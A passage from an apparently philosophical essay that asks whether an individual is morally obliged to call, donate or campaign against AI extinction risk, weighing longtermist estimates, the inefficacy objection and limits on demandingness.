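He begins with cumulative risk, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens at least once over a long period. For all 10¹⁶ lives to be lived, humanity has to survive a billion years, or 10 million centuries. If the risk in each century is r, the chance of surviving N centuries is (1 − r)^N. Several well-known estimates put the risk for this century at 15% to 20%. If it stayed at 20%, humanity would have about an 11% chance of lasting ten centuries and a one in five billion chance of lasting a hundred. Even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years would require a risk below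 two in a million per century, about 100,000 times lower than those estimates. Bostrom's tiny reduction in cumulative risk therefore requires a very large reduction in the risk per century. Ruth might help make this century safer, but she can do very little about risks in the distant future.

The next correction is for background risk. If people prevent an AI catastrophe, their descendants will still face pandemics, wars and the dangers of new technologies. If the risk of extinction is a constant r per century, humanity can expect (1 − r)/r more centuries after this one, which is four if r is 20% and 99 if r is 1%. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ lives then falls to 4 billion at 20% and about 100 billion at 1%.

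Thorstad applies these two corrections to a published model of a $250 billion programme to cut the risk from biological catastrophes by 1%. On the model's most favourable assumptions, the programme costs between 12.5 cents and $5 per year of life saved. Adding a background risk of 20% per century raises the cost to between $50 and $200. Assuming as well that the programme makes only the present century safer raises it to between $250 and $1,000. Good global health charities can save a year of life for about $100.

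The last correction concerns population. Bostrom and MacAskill estimate how many people the Earth could support and assume that about that many will live on it. Demographers instead start from how many children people are likely to have. Women had more than five on average in 1965 and now have about 2.3, and in most rich countries the average has been below two for decades. If the worldwide average settles at 1.66, one projection is that 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even if no catastrophe happens.

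The table applies these figures to the example in which $1 billion lowers the risk by one in a million. Every row includes the 8 billion people now alive.

| Assumption about the future | Lives at stake | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8 billion | $125,000 |
| Bostrom's billion years | 10¹⁶ | 10 cents |
| 10 billion people per century, 1% risk per century | about 1 trillion | about $1,000 |
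| 10 billion people per century, 20% risk per century | 48 billion | about $21,000 |
| Falling birth rates, no later catastrophe | 28 to 38 billion | $26,000 to $36,000 |

After the corrections, counting future people makes the spending about 4 to 125 times as valuable, rather than more than a million times. This is enough for the spending to do more good than the nets only in the 1% case, so Ruth can't assume that future generations will justify every campaign with some chance of working.

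The population estimate seems to be the weakest part of Thorstad's case, because nobody can know how many children people will want in the year 2500. Groups that have many children might come to make up most of humanity, or technology might make raising children much easier. Thorstad replies that birth rates are also falling in the most fertile groups, and that washing machines and disposable diapers didn't stop the decline. He leaves out digital minds, which could be far more numerous than people. But even if the demographers are wrong, Bostrom's numbers would still require humanity to survive for millions of years and its population to stay high throughout.

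### Why a high risk can make prevention worth less

*High risk, low reward* argues that the corrections often commit a pessimist about the future to the counterintuitive conclusion that the more dangerous the world is, the less valuable it is to make it safer.

In the paper's simplest model, every century of human life has the same value and carries the same risk. Removing all of this century's risk is then worth exactly one century of human life, whether the risk was 20% or 2%. A higher risk means there is more danger to remove, but also that the survivors probably won't last as long, and the two effects cancel out. If people can lower the risk only by a fixed number of percentage points, the reduction is worth less when the risk is higher. One point is worth ten times as much when the risk is 2% as when it is 20%.

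A pessimist can escape this result by believing that the danger is temporary, which Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis. Someone who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of this weekend, but can expect a long and happy life afterwards, should do a great deal to survive until Monday. If she faces the same chance every day for a year, she is almost certain to die whatever she does, and would do better to enjoy the time she has. Similarly, if the risk to humanity is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth about 16 centuries of human life. If the dangerous period lasts 50 centuries instead, the same cut is worth a tenth of a century.

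Thorstad doubts that humanity will become safe so quickly, since new technology created most of the danger and more new technology is coming. But he deliberately leaves aside the argument that matters most to people who worry about AI, which is that a superintelligence on humanity's side could manage all the other risks. If Ruth believes this, the next few decades could decide whether humanity has a very long future, and some of the astronomical value is restored. She would need good reason to expect a safe future as well as a dangerous present. Stop AI's supporters can't easily use this argument, because they want to ban such systems permanently.

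### Very small chances of very large gains

Even people who accept the large numbers may not want to act on them. In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) imagines a mugger who asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days of life. Pascal doesn't believe him, but he does believe in maximising the expected number of happy days. He gives the mugger a one in 10 quadrillion chance of telling the truth, which makes the offer worth 100 happy days. That is more than the wallet is worth to him, so he hands it over. If Pascal had been more suspicious, the mugger could have promised more.

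Philosophers use the term "fanaticism" for giving too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous gains. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint and appeals to the tiny but realistic chances that everyday acts affect the whole future of humanity. With 10³⁶ lives at stake, such chances could make almost any favour urgent.

This applies to Ruth even though the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, because her own chance of preventing one is far smaller. Suppose she gives $1,000 towards the $1 billion that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points, and each dollar lowers it by the same amount. Her gift lowers the risk by one in a billion. In expectation it saves eight lives, but it will almost certainly save nobody. If she spent the $1,000 on nets at $5,000 a life, she would save only a fifth of a life in expectation, but would have roughly a one in five chance of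 saving a child.

Preferring the campaign on these figures isn't obviously fanatical. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* compares working on such causes to voting, which people don't usually regard as giving in to a mugger. Together, a million donors who each give $1,000 have a one in a thousand chance of saving 8 billion people. If each ignores her own chance because it is so small, they lose the larger chance. It would be strange if the same $1 billion were well spent only when one rich donor gave it.

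The comparison with voting requires the whole effort to have a reasonable chance of success. Voters know that somebody will win and that officials will count the ballots, while the 0.1 points are a guess. Suppose the entire $1 billion had only a one in a trillion chance of preventing extinction, and campaigners defended it by pointing to the population of the Milky Way. Pooling the donations wouldn't help, and Ruth would be in much the same position as Pascal. It is a separate question whether the result is likely to depend on her contribution.

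### Duties that don't depend on adding up lives

A person can reject this arithmetic and still think that humanity ought to prevent its own extinction. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, finds three grounds for this in Aquinas. First, individuals may stay celibate, but God gave humanity as a whole the task of continuing the species, and people would fail at it completely and forever if they wiped themselves out. Second, they would be guilty of pride, because they would have overestimated their control of their own inventions and taken a decision about life and death that belongs to God. Third, they would destroy the only bodily creatures made in God's image.

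Riedener sees reducing these risks as part of humanity's duty not to endanger people, rather than as charity. He compares humanity to a driver who speeds through a crossing to get to a meeting on time. The driver doesn't intend to hit anyone, but he breaks this duty, and he can't make up for it by giving generously to the poor. Riedener thinks humanity likewise can't excuse a failure to guard against extinction by doing good elsewhere, so comparing costs with GiveWell's would be irrelevant. The same ethics forbids killing, lying or stealing to reduce the risk.

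This is a powerful explanation of why building a dangerous technology carelessly is wrong, but it is less clear what obligations it implies for Ruth. Riedener mostly discusses what humanity ought to do together and doesn't settle what each person ought to do. If anyone is driving the car, it is the AI companies and the governments that license them, and a pharmacist is more like someone on the pavement. Riedener does think Christians have strong reasons to give money to the cause. He also limits his main argument to cases in which humanity dies out before another intelligence replaces it. The argument might not cover an AI that killed everyone and carried on by itself, although people would still have failed to continue the species and trusted too much in their own control.

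The obligation might also rest on the rights of future people. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, argues that people who are likely enough to exist in the future already have rights against people alive today. Suppose the present generation spends money on trivial comforts when that money could have protected people 2,000 years from now from the worst of climate change. Floris thinks the present generation wrongs those people when it makes that choice, even if someone later solves the problem and they are never harmed.

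But he thinks future people's rights are weaker than those of people now alive. He reasons that future people matter now because they will be persons, so actually being a person must be more valuable. When equally serious interests conflict, he puts the living first. A government that has to choose between protecting the distant future from disaster and feeding people who are starving today should feed the starving. On this view the far future is one important priority among several, while many admirers of Bostrom's numbers want to give it more weight.

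Floris is also concerned with people who will probably exist, and sets aside those who might have existed but never will. If AI kills everyone, the people who would have lived in the year 4000 will never exist, and it is hard to say whose rights the catastrophe violated. His account applies more easily to another kind of existential catastrophe, in which humanity survives but permanently loses control of its future to machines. Billions of people would then be born into that condition and could complain that earlier generations had risked it for convenience.

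### If extinction is no worse than the deaths

Parfit asked people to compare a war that kills 99% of humanity with one that kills everybody. He thought the second would be many times worse, because it would also prevent all the lives, art and science that could have followed. Some philosophers object that people have reason to make those who exist happy but no comparable reason to create more happy people, since nobody suffers by never being born. Someone who accepts this and sees no separate value in art, science or the survival of the species will think extinction is exactly as bad as the deaths it involves, so that with 8 billion people alive, the second war would be worse than the first by 80 million deaths.

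This view implies that if everyone happily decided to have no more children and humanity died out in comfort, nothing bad would have happened, which many people find hard to accept. But the view weakens the argument from rescue less than it may seem to, because anyone who holds it can ignore the dispute between Bostrom and Thorstad and use the first calculation, which counted only people now alive. By that calculation, spending $1 billion would match the best charities if it reduced the risk by 0.0025 percentage points.

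The comparison between extinction and smaller disasters changes. On this view, a 1% chance that everyone dies is no worse than a 10% chance of a pandemic that kills 800 million people. Ruth would have no reason to favour AI campaigns over work on pandemics unless the campaigns prevented more deaths for the money.

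## Whether one person's contribution makes a difference

Suppose Ruth decides that a campaign for a treaty is worth supporting. She might still think that her help won't affect whether governments sign, so it can't be wrong for her to stay at home. Philosophers call this the inefficacy objection. Someone who makes it can accept that the campaign as a whole matters a great deal.

In Singer's pond case, one person is enough to save the child, so no bystander can excuse herself by pointing at the others. This doesn't answer the objection that one person's contribution to getting a treaty makes no difference, because a treaty takes far more than one person, and once enough people have joined, one more is unnecessary. Freiman (2023), in *Is It All For Nothing?*, imagines a town that will flood unless enough residents help to build a levee. If far too few are helping, a resident who joins them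 will tire herself out without preventing the flood, and it is hard to see why she would be obliged to help.

But everyone in the town can reason the same way. Fanciullo points out in *What Is the Point of Helping?* that if nobody has a reason to act differently, and everyone acts on the reasons they have, the group will bring about the bad outcome.

### Sunday drives and unsafe bridges

The best-known defence of inaction on these grounds is about climate change. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), the philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues that people have no moral obligation to refrain from driving a gas-guzzling car for fun on a Sunday afternoon, because the planet will warm just as much if a driver stays at home and nobody could trace a storm or a drought to the trip. He compares the drive to pouring a quart of water into a river that is already flooding, though he allows that it might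 be morally better not to go. *What's Wrong with Joyguzzling?* (Kingston and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2018) defends the same view, but only for "reasonable amounts" of emissions.

Sinnott-Armstrong does think that people have a duty to get their governments to act. If a bridge is unsafe, a citizen doesn't have to fill in one of the cracks herself, but she should press the government to repair the bridge. By the same reasoning, Ruth wouldn't have to stop using chatbots, but she might have to write to her representative.

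Freiman replies that political action is usually just as futile as driving less. An American has roughly a one in 60 million chance of casting the decisive vote in a presidential election, and a protest will normally achieve as much with one fewer marcher. Political action also takes effort, since a voter who wants to help the climate has to spend hours finding out which policies would work. Freiman argues only that if futility cancels the duty to cut one's emissions, it also cancels the duty to support better laws. He doesn't say whether people have a duty to cut their emissions.

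Freiman considers a reply based on a stampede. Anyone who stops running will be trampled, but everyone holds a button, and the stampede will end peacefully if more than half of them press their buttons. They seem obliged to press, even though they needn't stop running. He answers that this depends on how likely the button is to work and how much effort pressing it takes. If a button had a one in 60 million chance of working and someone had to press it all Saturday, he doubts that she would be obliged to. Similarly, people are permitted to drive out for ice cream despite a tiny chance that their brakes will fail and they will hit a crowd.

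The ice cream comparison works because a car can hit only a limited number of people. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million of the 8 billion people now alive, in expectation. If a vote had a one in 60 million chance of deciding whether the risk fell by that much, it would save about 1.3 lives on average. That is worth spending a Saturday pressing a button, or reading about candidates, provided the voter then picks the right one.

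### A small chance of tipping the balance

The philosopher Allan Gibbard answered the objection this way in 1971, and Parfit applied similar reasoning to voting in 1984. Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) develops the argument with the example of someone buying a chicken from a butcher who orders another crate of 25 each time he has sold 25. Of every 25 purchases, 24 make no difference, and the other one causes a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many the butcher has sold has a one in 25 chance of causing 25 chickens to suffer, so on average she causes one to suffer, just as if the butcher had ordered a replacement for hers.

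In general, if *n* people act and one of them triggers a total harm *B*, each can expect to cause *B*/*n*. Kagan concludes that people should avoid such acts when the expected harm is greater than the expected benefit. The same reasoning applies to people trying to do good together.

Suppose a government will sign the treaty if enough people join the campaign, and that signing would lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, saving about 80 million lives in expectation. Turnout is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1 million, and the threshold lies somewhere in that range. Ruth's joining makes the difference if the campaign would otherwise fall exactly one person short. The chance of that is about one in a million, so she saves about 80 lives in expectation. The answer is the same if she knows the turnout but the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in that range.

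Politicians don't wait for an exact number of supporters before acting, but the calculation doesn't need them to. If the probability that the government signs rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the campaign grows to a million people, each person raises it by one in a million.

Giving everyone an equal share of the credit would be the wrong way to reach this figure. Kagan takes an example from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four could have done it. If each could claim five lives, the fifth person would seem right to join the others even if that meant leaving someone else to die. But her help would save no one, and the person she left would die. Wiblin's claim that the public as a whole can have an enormous effect is about the whole group, so Ruth also needs some idea of how likely the group is to need one more person.

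### Distance from the threshold

Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that the chance of being pivotal is often far lower than Kagan supposes. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 T-shirts at the start of every month. He always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and the rest to a neighbour who burns them. If he ever sold more than 18,000 to customers in a month, he would print 25,000 the next time. One more sale could therefore make him print 5,000 more shirts. But a customer who knows all this shouldn't think she has a one in 5,000 chance of causing it, because sales will almost certainly end up thousands short of the threshold whether or not she buys a shirt.

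Budolfson thinks the meat industry has similar buffers. Shops throw away some of their meat or sell it for dog food, and ranchers decide how many cattle to raise mainly by what their land and money allow. A single shopper's choice is therefore almost certain not to change how many cattle are raised. He argues more generally that the chance of being pivotal depends less on how many people are involved than on how far they are likely to be from the threshold.

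The same thing can happen to a campaign. Suppose Ruth's best forecast of turnout is a bell curve centred on 500,000 with a standard deviation of 50,000, so turnout has roughly a two in three chance of falling between 450,000 and 550,000. As before, a treaty is worth 80 million lives. The table shows her chance of being pivotal, and the lives she can expect to save, for different thresholds.

| People needed | Chance that Ruth is pivotal | Lives saved in expectation |
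|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 1 in 125,000 | 640 |
| 600,000 | 1 in 930,000 | 86 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 370 million | 0.2 |
| 900,000 | 1 in 10¹⁹ | almost none |

If the government needed to see 900,000 people, Ruth's effort would be practically worthless. Even counting the 10¹⁶ future lives in Bostrom's estimate, she would save only about one hundred-thousandth of a life. The same would be true if the campaign needed only 100,000 people, because it would almost certainly succeed without her.

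But the figure in the last row requires extraordinary confidence in the forecast. Suppose Ruth is 99% sure of the bell curve but thinks there is a 1% chance that it is worthless and turnout could be anything from 0 to 1 million. She then saves 0.8 lives in expectation, nearly all of it from that 1% chance. Richard has years of sales figures, and Budolfson can study how ranchers make decisions, but nobody has comparable records for treaties on superintelligence. A frightening accident could also double a campaign's support in a week. Budolfson notes that his reasoning is more controversial for elections, because voters may not have reliable enough information about who is ahead.

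His argument is therefore a good reason for Ruth to avoid a campaign that is clearly hopeless or sure to win, but not to stay out of politics in general, because political forecasts are usually much worse than Richard's.

### Helping without being pivotal

Some philosophers think the focus on pivotal acts is misguided. Nefsky (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, defends the ordinary thought that people should join in because doing so could help. She argues that an act can help bring about a result even if the result would have been the same without it. Contributions that make progress towards the result count as help, but superfluous ones do not.

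In *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024) use one of Nefsky's examples to show what she means by "superfluous". Three people meet two starving hikers beside a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One of the three has a $5 bill, another has a $10 bill, and the third has a quarter. The bills together buy three bars, and adding the quarter would not buy another, so the third person has little or no reason to put it in.

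If this is right, Ruth can help a campaign that might still fail for lack of people, even if she is very unlikely to decide the outcome. This fits how people talk about such efforts. Someone who spent a year campaigning for a law that passed by a wide margin would say she had helped, and her friends would agree.

But Ruth also has to decide which campaign to help and how. Nye and colleagues argue that on any plausible theory, the strength of a person's reason to contribute must be proportional to the expected benefit of contributing. Otherwise the theory can't explain why people should spend more time organising unions or canvassing in tight elections, and less time arguing with hostile strangers on social media. They think Nefsky's account fails this test, and that she could repair it by using a person's chance of making a difference as the measure of how much that person helps. Ruth would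 then have to estimate probabilities again, although she could still describe what she is doing as helping.

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky raises a separate objection to expected value reasoning, which applies even if the calculations are right. Nefsky compares Ms. Lavish, who drives her SUV for fun most Sundays and constantly flies on holiday, with Ms. Green, who lives in a tiny flat and occasionally drives to the woods for a hike. One of Green's drives can produce as much carbon dioxide as one of Lavish's and give as much pleasure. If the expected harm makes Lavish's drive wrong, it makes Green's wrong too, which seems far too strict. If the harm is too small to make Green's drive wrong, then each of Lavish's drives is fine too.

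Nefsky suggests that the duty is to keep emissions low enough over time. On this view, Green may take her drive, but Lavish has to change how she lives. Nefsky notes that petitions and protests raise the same problem. If saving 80 lives in expectation obliges Ruth to give up this evening, it will usually oblige her to give up tomorrow evening too. A duty to do enough over the years would let her miss a particular march to see a film, but not miss every march for that reason. Nefsky leaves open how much is enough, but Ruth still has to choose work that has some prospect of doing good.

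### Whether partial success only brings delay

These calculations treat success as a single event, the signing of a treaty. In practice, a campaign might get only a local ban on data centres, or a law that binds one country. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, thinks such victories achieve very little. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), he argues that shutting down 5% of AI research would slightly delay everyone's death rather than prevent 5% of the deaths. The delay would be less than 5%, because researchers work in parallel and the rest would carry on.

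Yudkowsky contrasts stopping AI with causes in which results are roughly proportional to effort. People who stop one coal-fired power station, for example, leave the world a little cooler. But a superintelligence built in Iceland could kill people in Ohio, so he thinks a ban has to work everywhere. He also thinks the industry would quickly replace any person or company that dropped out. If the head of Google DeepMind tried to close the company's laboratory, its owners would replace him. If one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it had been using, since Nvidia can't make enough to meet demand.

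If he is right, a town that keeps out a data centre may hold down its electricity bills but won't make anyone safer from extinction. A boycott of one AI company would mostly move customers and chips to its rivals. Nefsky quotes the philosopher Garrett Cullity's view that people don't send an effective political signal just by using less energy, but can by joining a lobbying movement. By that reasoning, Ruth wouldn't send one just by cancelling her subscription, though a boycott that people announce and organise would be closer to lobbying.

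Gradual reform is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky told supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. The supporters later improved their inadequate proposal by adding a ban on exporting AI chips to countries without similar rules, and he thinks he may have influenced the change. Irreplaceable is counting on a similar progression, from anger about electricity bills to federal rules.

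Delaying a catastrophe also has value, even if it still happens. Suppose that cutting research by 5% would postpone a catastrophe by a month. If the catastrophe is coming, 8 billion people get another month, or about 670 million years of life in total. Ruth puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so the expected gain is about 67 million years. In the other 90% of cases, people may wait a month longer for new medicines, which could cancel much of the gain.

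The month might also give governments time to act. Suppose it raises the chance of a treaty by a quarter of a percentage point, and that a treaty would cut the risk from 10% to 4%. The delay then lowers the risk by 0.015 percentage points, which saves 1.2 million lives in expectation. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how even a short delay can be valuable if governments or safety researchers use the time. Otherwise, the only benefit is the extra month of life.

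Partial safeguards would have more value than Yudkowsky allows if the danger depends partly on how carefully companies work. A rule that made companies catch one in ten of the failures that would otherwise end in extinction would lower Ruth's estimate of the risk from 10% to 9%. Yudkowsky expects such safeguards to fail, because methods that control weaker systems would not work on something much smarter than people, and nobody would get a second try. Someone who puts the risk at 10% presumably thinks there is a good chance of building such systems safely, so she has more reason than he does to value better precautions.

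Yudkowsky's own precedent is also a partial success. He points out that countries greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without a world dictatorship, contrary to what some people feared in the 1940s and 1950s. They didn't stop it altogether, but the effort was still worthwhile. He could fairly answer that the world can survive one more nuclear power but not one hostile superintelligence.

This dispute affects Ruth's chance of making a difference. Suppose the one-point reduction comes in ten equal steps instead of all at once, with a new rule whenever the campaign gains another 100,000 people. Turnout again centres on 500,000. Ruth has almost no chance of triggering the rule that needs 900,000 people, but she has a one in 125,000 chance of triggering the one that needs 500,000, which would save 8 million lives in expectation. Counting the steps on either side, she saves about 80 lives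 on average, compared with almost none when the whole reduction depended on reaching 900,000. If Yudkowsky is right that only a worldwide ban would help, these steps don't exist, and she has to care much more about whether the campaign can win that ban.

### Letters, money and marches

Contacting a politician is the least demanding thing campaigners ask people to do. ControlAI argues that each message matters because most politicians don't know that AI poses a risk of extinction. If so, the first few letters an office receives should matter more than the five-hundredth. But ControlAI is a campaign assessing its own methods, and it gives no measurements to support its argument.

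Experiments offer better evidence. In a 2015 study, Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole had constituents phone randomly chosen Michigan state legislators about a bill. The calls made those legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support it. This is a large effect for so little effort, but it came from a group of callers, and the bill was an ordinary state law. Members of Congress hear from many more people, and a treaty that would restrain some of the world's richest companies has much stronger opponents.

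A rough calculation shows how much one call to a legislator might matter. Suppose 50 callers together make a legislator 12 points more likely to support a bill, so that each adds about a quarter of a point. Suppose there is a one in 100 chance that this legislator's vote decides whether the bill passes, and a one in 1,000 chance that passing it leads to a treaty that would not otherwise have happened. If the treaty is worth 80 million lives, each call saves about two lives in expectation. Any of these guesses could be badly wrong. But if the result is a thousand times too high, a three-minute call is still worthwhile, because it does as much good as giving about $10 to GiveWell's mosquito-net programme.

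Freiman's point about informed voting applies here too. A caller who supports a bad bill because it has "AI safety" in its title may do harm, so Ruth should count reading about the bill as part of the time a call takes. She has already done much of the general reading, and a trustworthy group's summary could save her some of the remaining work.

Money works more like Kagan's crates of chickens. Suppose a campaign group hires another organiser whenever it receives an extra $80,000. If Ruth gives $1,000 without knowing how close the group is to that amount, she has a one in 80 chance of triggering a hire. On average, she pays for an eightieth of an organiser. A group with large reserves could, like Richard, have so much slack that her gift changes nothing for years. Gates's claim that protest and outreach groups could use more money within weeks suggests many have no such slack, though donors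 should ask each group what it would do with more.

Even if the donation reliably pays for an organiser, her work might not affect any law. She would face the same problem of inefficacy as Ruth, on a larger scale. She might bring in 500 supporters, which makes her about 500 times as likely to be pivotal as Ruth alone, but her chance is still very small if the campaign is 400,000 people short. Freiman thinks people who want to help the poor do much more by donating than by voting for redistribution, because a gift can help someone whether or not a government changes its policy, but donors to a political campaign don't have that assurance.

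A march takes a whole day and may involve a long journey, and the crowd will look the same without Ruth. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protests was 90% confident that peaceful ones work, while another warned that publication bias could distort such reviews. Even if peaceful protests work, Ruth would still have to work out what one more marcher adds. She might be the reason a local reporter covers a march of 20 people, but she almost certainly won't be the reason one covers a march of 100,000.

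MIRI's pledge to march in Washington removes some of this uncertainty, because nobody has to go until 100,000 people have signed. Kagan imagines a butcher's counter with a light that turns yellow when the next sale will trigger an order, so shoppers know when their choice matters. A public count of pledges would work similarly. If it stood at 3,000 after two years, Ruth could sign without expecting to lose a day's work, while at 99,000 she would have good reason to sign and to ask her friends to sign that week.

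## How much a person can be asked to give, and who owes more

Suppose Ruth earns $60,000 a year, and an organiser asks her to make a three-minute call to her representative, donate 10% of her income, and leave her career for a full-time campaign job that pays $35,000. The donation would be $6,000 a year, the same share as in Giving What We Can's best-known pledge. If the hopeful estimates are right, each of these would do enough good to far outweigh Ruth's sacrifice, and so would whatever the organiser asked for next.

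### Demands that never end

The demandingness objection holds that a moral theory can't be right if it requires people to give up too much. Its usual target is consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one that does the most good, with everyone's good counting equally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* points out that on this view it is wrong to watch television all evening if you could do more good at a food bank, and wrong to go to the food bank if you could do even more by delivering medical aid in Africa. No act is supererogatory, meaning good but beyond what duty requires, and people are never free to do less good than they could. Some consequentialists reply that morality is this demanding and that people just don't like to admit it.

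Since Singer's argument about famine, most philosophers who discuss the objection have had poverty in mind. Elizabeth Ashford, who defends utilitarianism, blames its heavy demands on the state of the world. In her view, extreme poverty is a constant emergency, and if it ended, people in rich countries could go back to their own lives. But Mogensen, in *Moral demands and the far future*, argues that the demands would continue even then.

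He borrows a model that economists use to work out how much each generation should save. Everyone within a generation is equally well off, so there are no poor people to help. Savings earn a return *r* for people's descendants, and humanity has a small chance *δ* of dying out in each period. If a 1% rise in consumption is worth the same to anyone, rich or poor, people should save about (*r* − *δ*)/*r* of what they produce. With a return of 4% and an extinction risk of 0.1%, that comes to 97.5%. The model is crude, but a more realistic version from the 1960s still gave a figure as high as 50%. Nobody in the model faces an emergency. People have to give up so much because their savings keep helping later generations, and each new generation is in the same position.

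Similarly, even if poverty ended tomorrow, the risk of extinction would still threaten Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives, or the much smaller number that remains after Thorstad's corrections.

Mogensen also points out that most of the people who would benefit don't exist yet, which weakens a popular reply to the demandingness objection. According to that reply, lenient moral views are demanding too, because they require a starving child to die so that someone like Ruth can keep her holiday. Future people can't make the same complaint. If humanity dies out, they will never be born. If it survives but life goes badly, most of the people alive then would not have existed had Ruth's generation acted differently, so it is hard to say that anyone has made them worse off, unless their lives are not worth living. Today's poor, however, lose out if donors spend their money on the far future instead. Mogensen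 says this makes him think utilitarianism is less plausible.

This part of his argument applies less well to AI than to dangers in the distant future. Ruth thinks the catastrophe could come within 20 years, so its victims would include billions of people who are already alive and could certainly complain.

*The tyranny of existential risk* (2024), a post on the EA Forum, complains that taking existential risks seriously leads to "the total subjugation of all other values". It considers ten ways to avoid this conclusion and replies to each. One is that campaigners may rest and see friends because this makes them more productive. The author finds it bleak to value friends for that reason, and notes that the excuse fails if the catastrophe would come before the extra productivity could help. Another is that someone may be unsure whether her efforts help or harm, but she would still have to work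 at finding out.

The post gives too little attention to the option of rejecting utilitarianism. It argues that even the ordinary principle that it is good to save lives when you can requires immense concern for the far future. But most people who accept that principle also think there is a limit to what they have to give up.

### Four ways to limit the duty

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler proposed that people may give their own interests more weight than a stranger's, perhaps up to ten times as much. He argued that people naturally care more about their own lives and projects, and that morality should leave room for this. With a weight of ten, Ruth could refuse to give up her life to save nine strangers, but not to save eleven.

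Suppose Ruth would accept an extra one in 1,000 chance of dying rather than lose the $6,000. Giving it away is then as bad for her as losing a thousandth of a life, and she may refuse only if the gift would save fewer than a hundredth of a life. The money would save 1.2 lives if spent on mosquito nets at $5,000 a life. If given to AI campaigns, it would save 48 lives on the hopeful estimate of $125 a life and about 0.05 on the gloomy estimate of $125,000. All of these are more than a hundredth of a life, so she has to give the money away. To be free to keep it rather than buy nets, she would have to count herself as worth more than 1,200 strangers.

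Mogensen argues that the far future makes this problem much worse. On Bostrom's estimate of future lives, a person may refuse to die to lower the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point only if she may count her own life more than 100 million times as much as a stranger's. With a weight that high, she could also let 1,000 people die rather than accept a one in 100,000 chance of dying herself, which is monstrous. If Thorstad is right and only about 48 billion lives are at stake, a weight of 480 would be enough, which is less absurd but still far more than ten.

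Some philosophers would let people give their own interests more weight as the sacrifice grows. A person might have to put up with a headache if the benefit to others were five times the harm to her, but not lose her legs unless the benefit were 20 or 30 times the harm. Some also think people have a special permission to decide the main course of their lives, even when another career would do somewhat more good without requiring a greater sacrifice. That would help justify Ruth keeping her job, though it is less clear that the permission would still apply if the campaign post could save thousands of people.

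Immanuel Kant considered helping others an imperfect duty, meaning that people must make the good of others one of their aims but have some freedom to choose when and how much to help. Ruth could give to malaria charities and leave AI to others, or do very little while her children are young and more later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this freedom might let her refuse to help even when helping would be no burden. Some of Kant's defenders reply that a person who won't make such a small effort hasn't really adopted the aim. This seems right about the phone call, but it doesn't settle whether 10% is too much for Ruth.

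She also has to consider what she has already done. In Singer's example, the rescuer saves one child and goes home. Ruth is more like someone who finds another drowning child in every pond she passes, for the rest of her life. Each rescue might be a small sacrifice, but together they could take up all her time.

Garrett Cullity offers a reason to think there must be a limit to how much a person can be asked to give. Suppose it is wrong for Ruth to spend $1,000 on her own pleasures, because the money could help people in need. If she gives it to them, they might spend it on similar pleasures, which would be wrong for them too. It would be strange if Ruth had a duty to help people do something that was wrong for her. So if they are allowed to enjoy some of the money, she is too. Richard Arneson replies that the money would do poorer people more good than it does Ruth, so giving it away is better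 even if such spending is wrong for everyone. Arneson may be right that Cullity hasn't found a contradiction. But most people want to save others so that those others can have lives with some enjoyment in them, and it would be odd to think it wrong to live such lives.

A fixed limit on lifetime sacrifice would have silly results, since a person who had reached it wouldn't have to spend another dollar to save a drowning child. It makes more sense to require a stronger reason for each further sacrifice. If Ruth has given $6,000 a year for a decade, asking for her career as well requires a stronger reason than asking for the career of a neighbour who has never given anything, but she should still do something as easy as making a phone call.

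Liam Murphy argues that people have to do only what would be their fair share if everyone else did theirs. Suppose all the useful work on AI risk would cost $50 billion a year and 500 million people could share the cost equally. On his view, Ruth would owe $100 a year. She might owe other shares for poverty or pandemics, but she wouldn't have to give $6,000 to AI campaigns to make up for people who give nothing.

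Critics of Murphy imagine two people who could save a third by paying $10 each, but one refuses. On Murphy's view, the other has no duty to pay the full $20, even though the third person will otherwise die. The same problem arises with AI. If only one person in 1,000 pays, the work gets $50 million instead of $50 billion, and Ruth could hardly justify to her children giving only $100.

Mogensen adds that fair shares may not reduce how much we must do for the far future at all. If everyone does their duty from now on, later generations will be careful too, so humanity will probably last longer, and protecting it now becomes even more important. Earlier generations' recklessness doesn't reduce Ruth's share either, since Murphy's rule considers only what people do from now on. But a more valuable future doesn't always require more work. If there are only so many useful things to do about AI,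 500 million people could share them and each have little to do, however much is at stake.

| Limit | One phone call | 10% of income | A new career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her interests count ten times (Scheffler) | Required | Required, for whichever cause does most good | Required if the hopeful estimates are right, unless she has a special permission to choose her career |
| Imperfect duty (Kant) | Hard to refuse | Her choice, if she helps enough in other ways | Her choice |
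| Past sacrifices count | Required | Probably required at first, less clearly as they add up | Optional once she has given a lot |
| Fair share (Murphy) | Probably required | Optional beyond her share | Optional |

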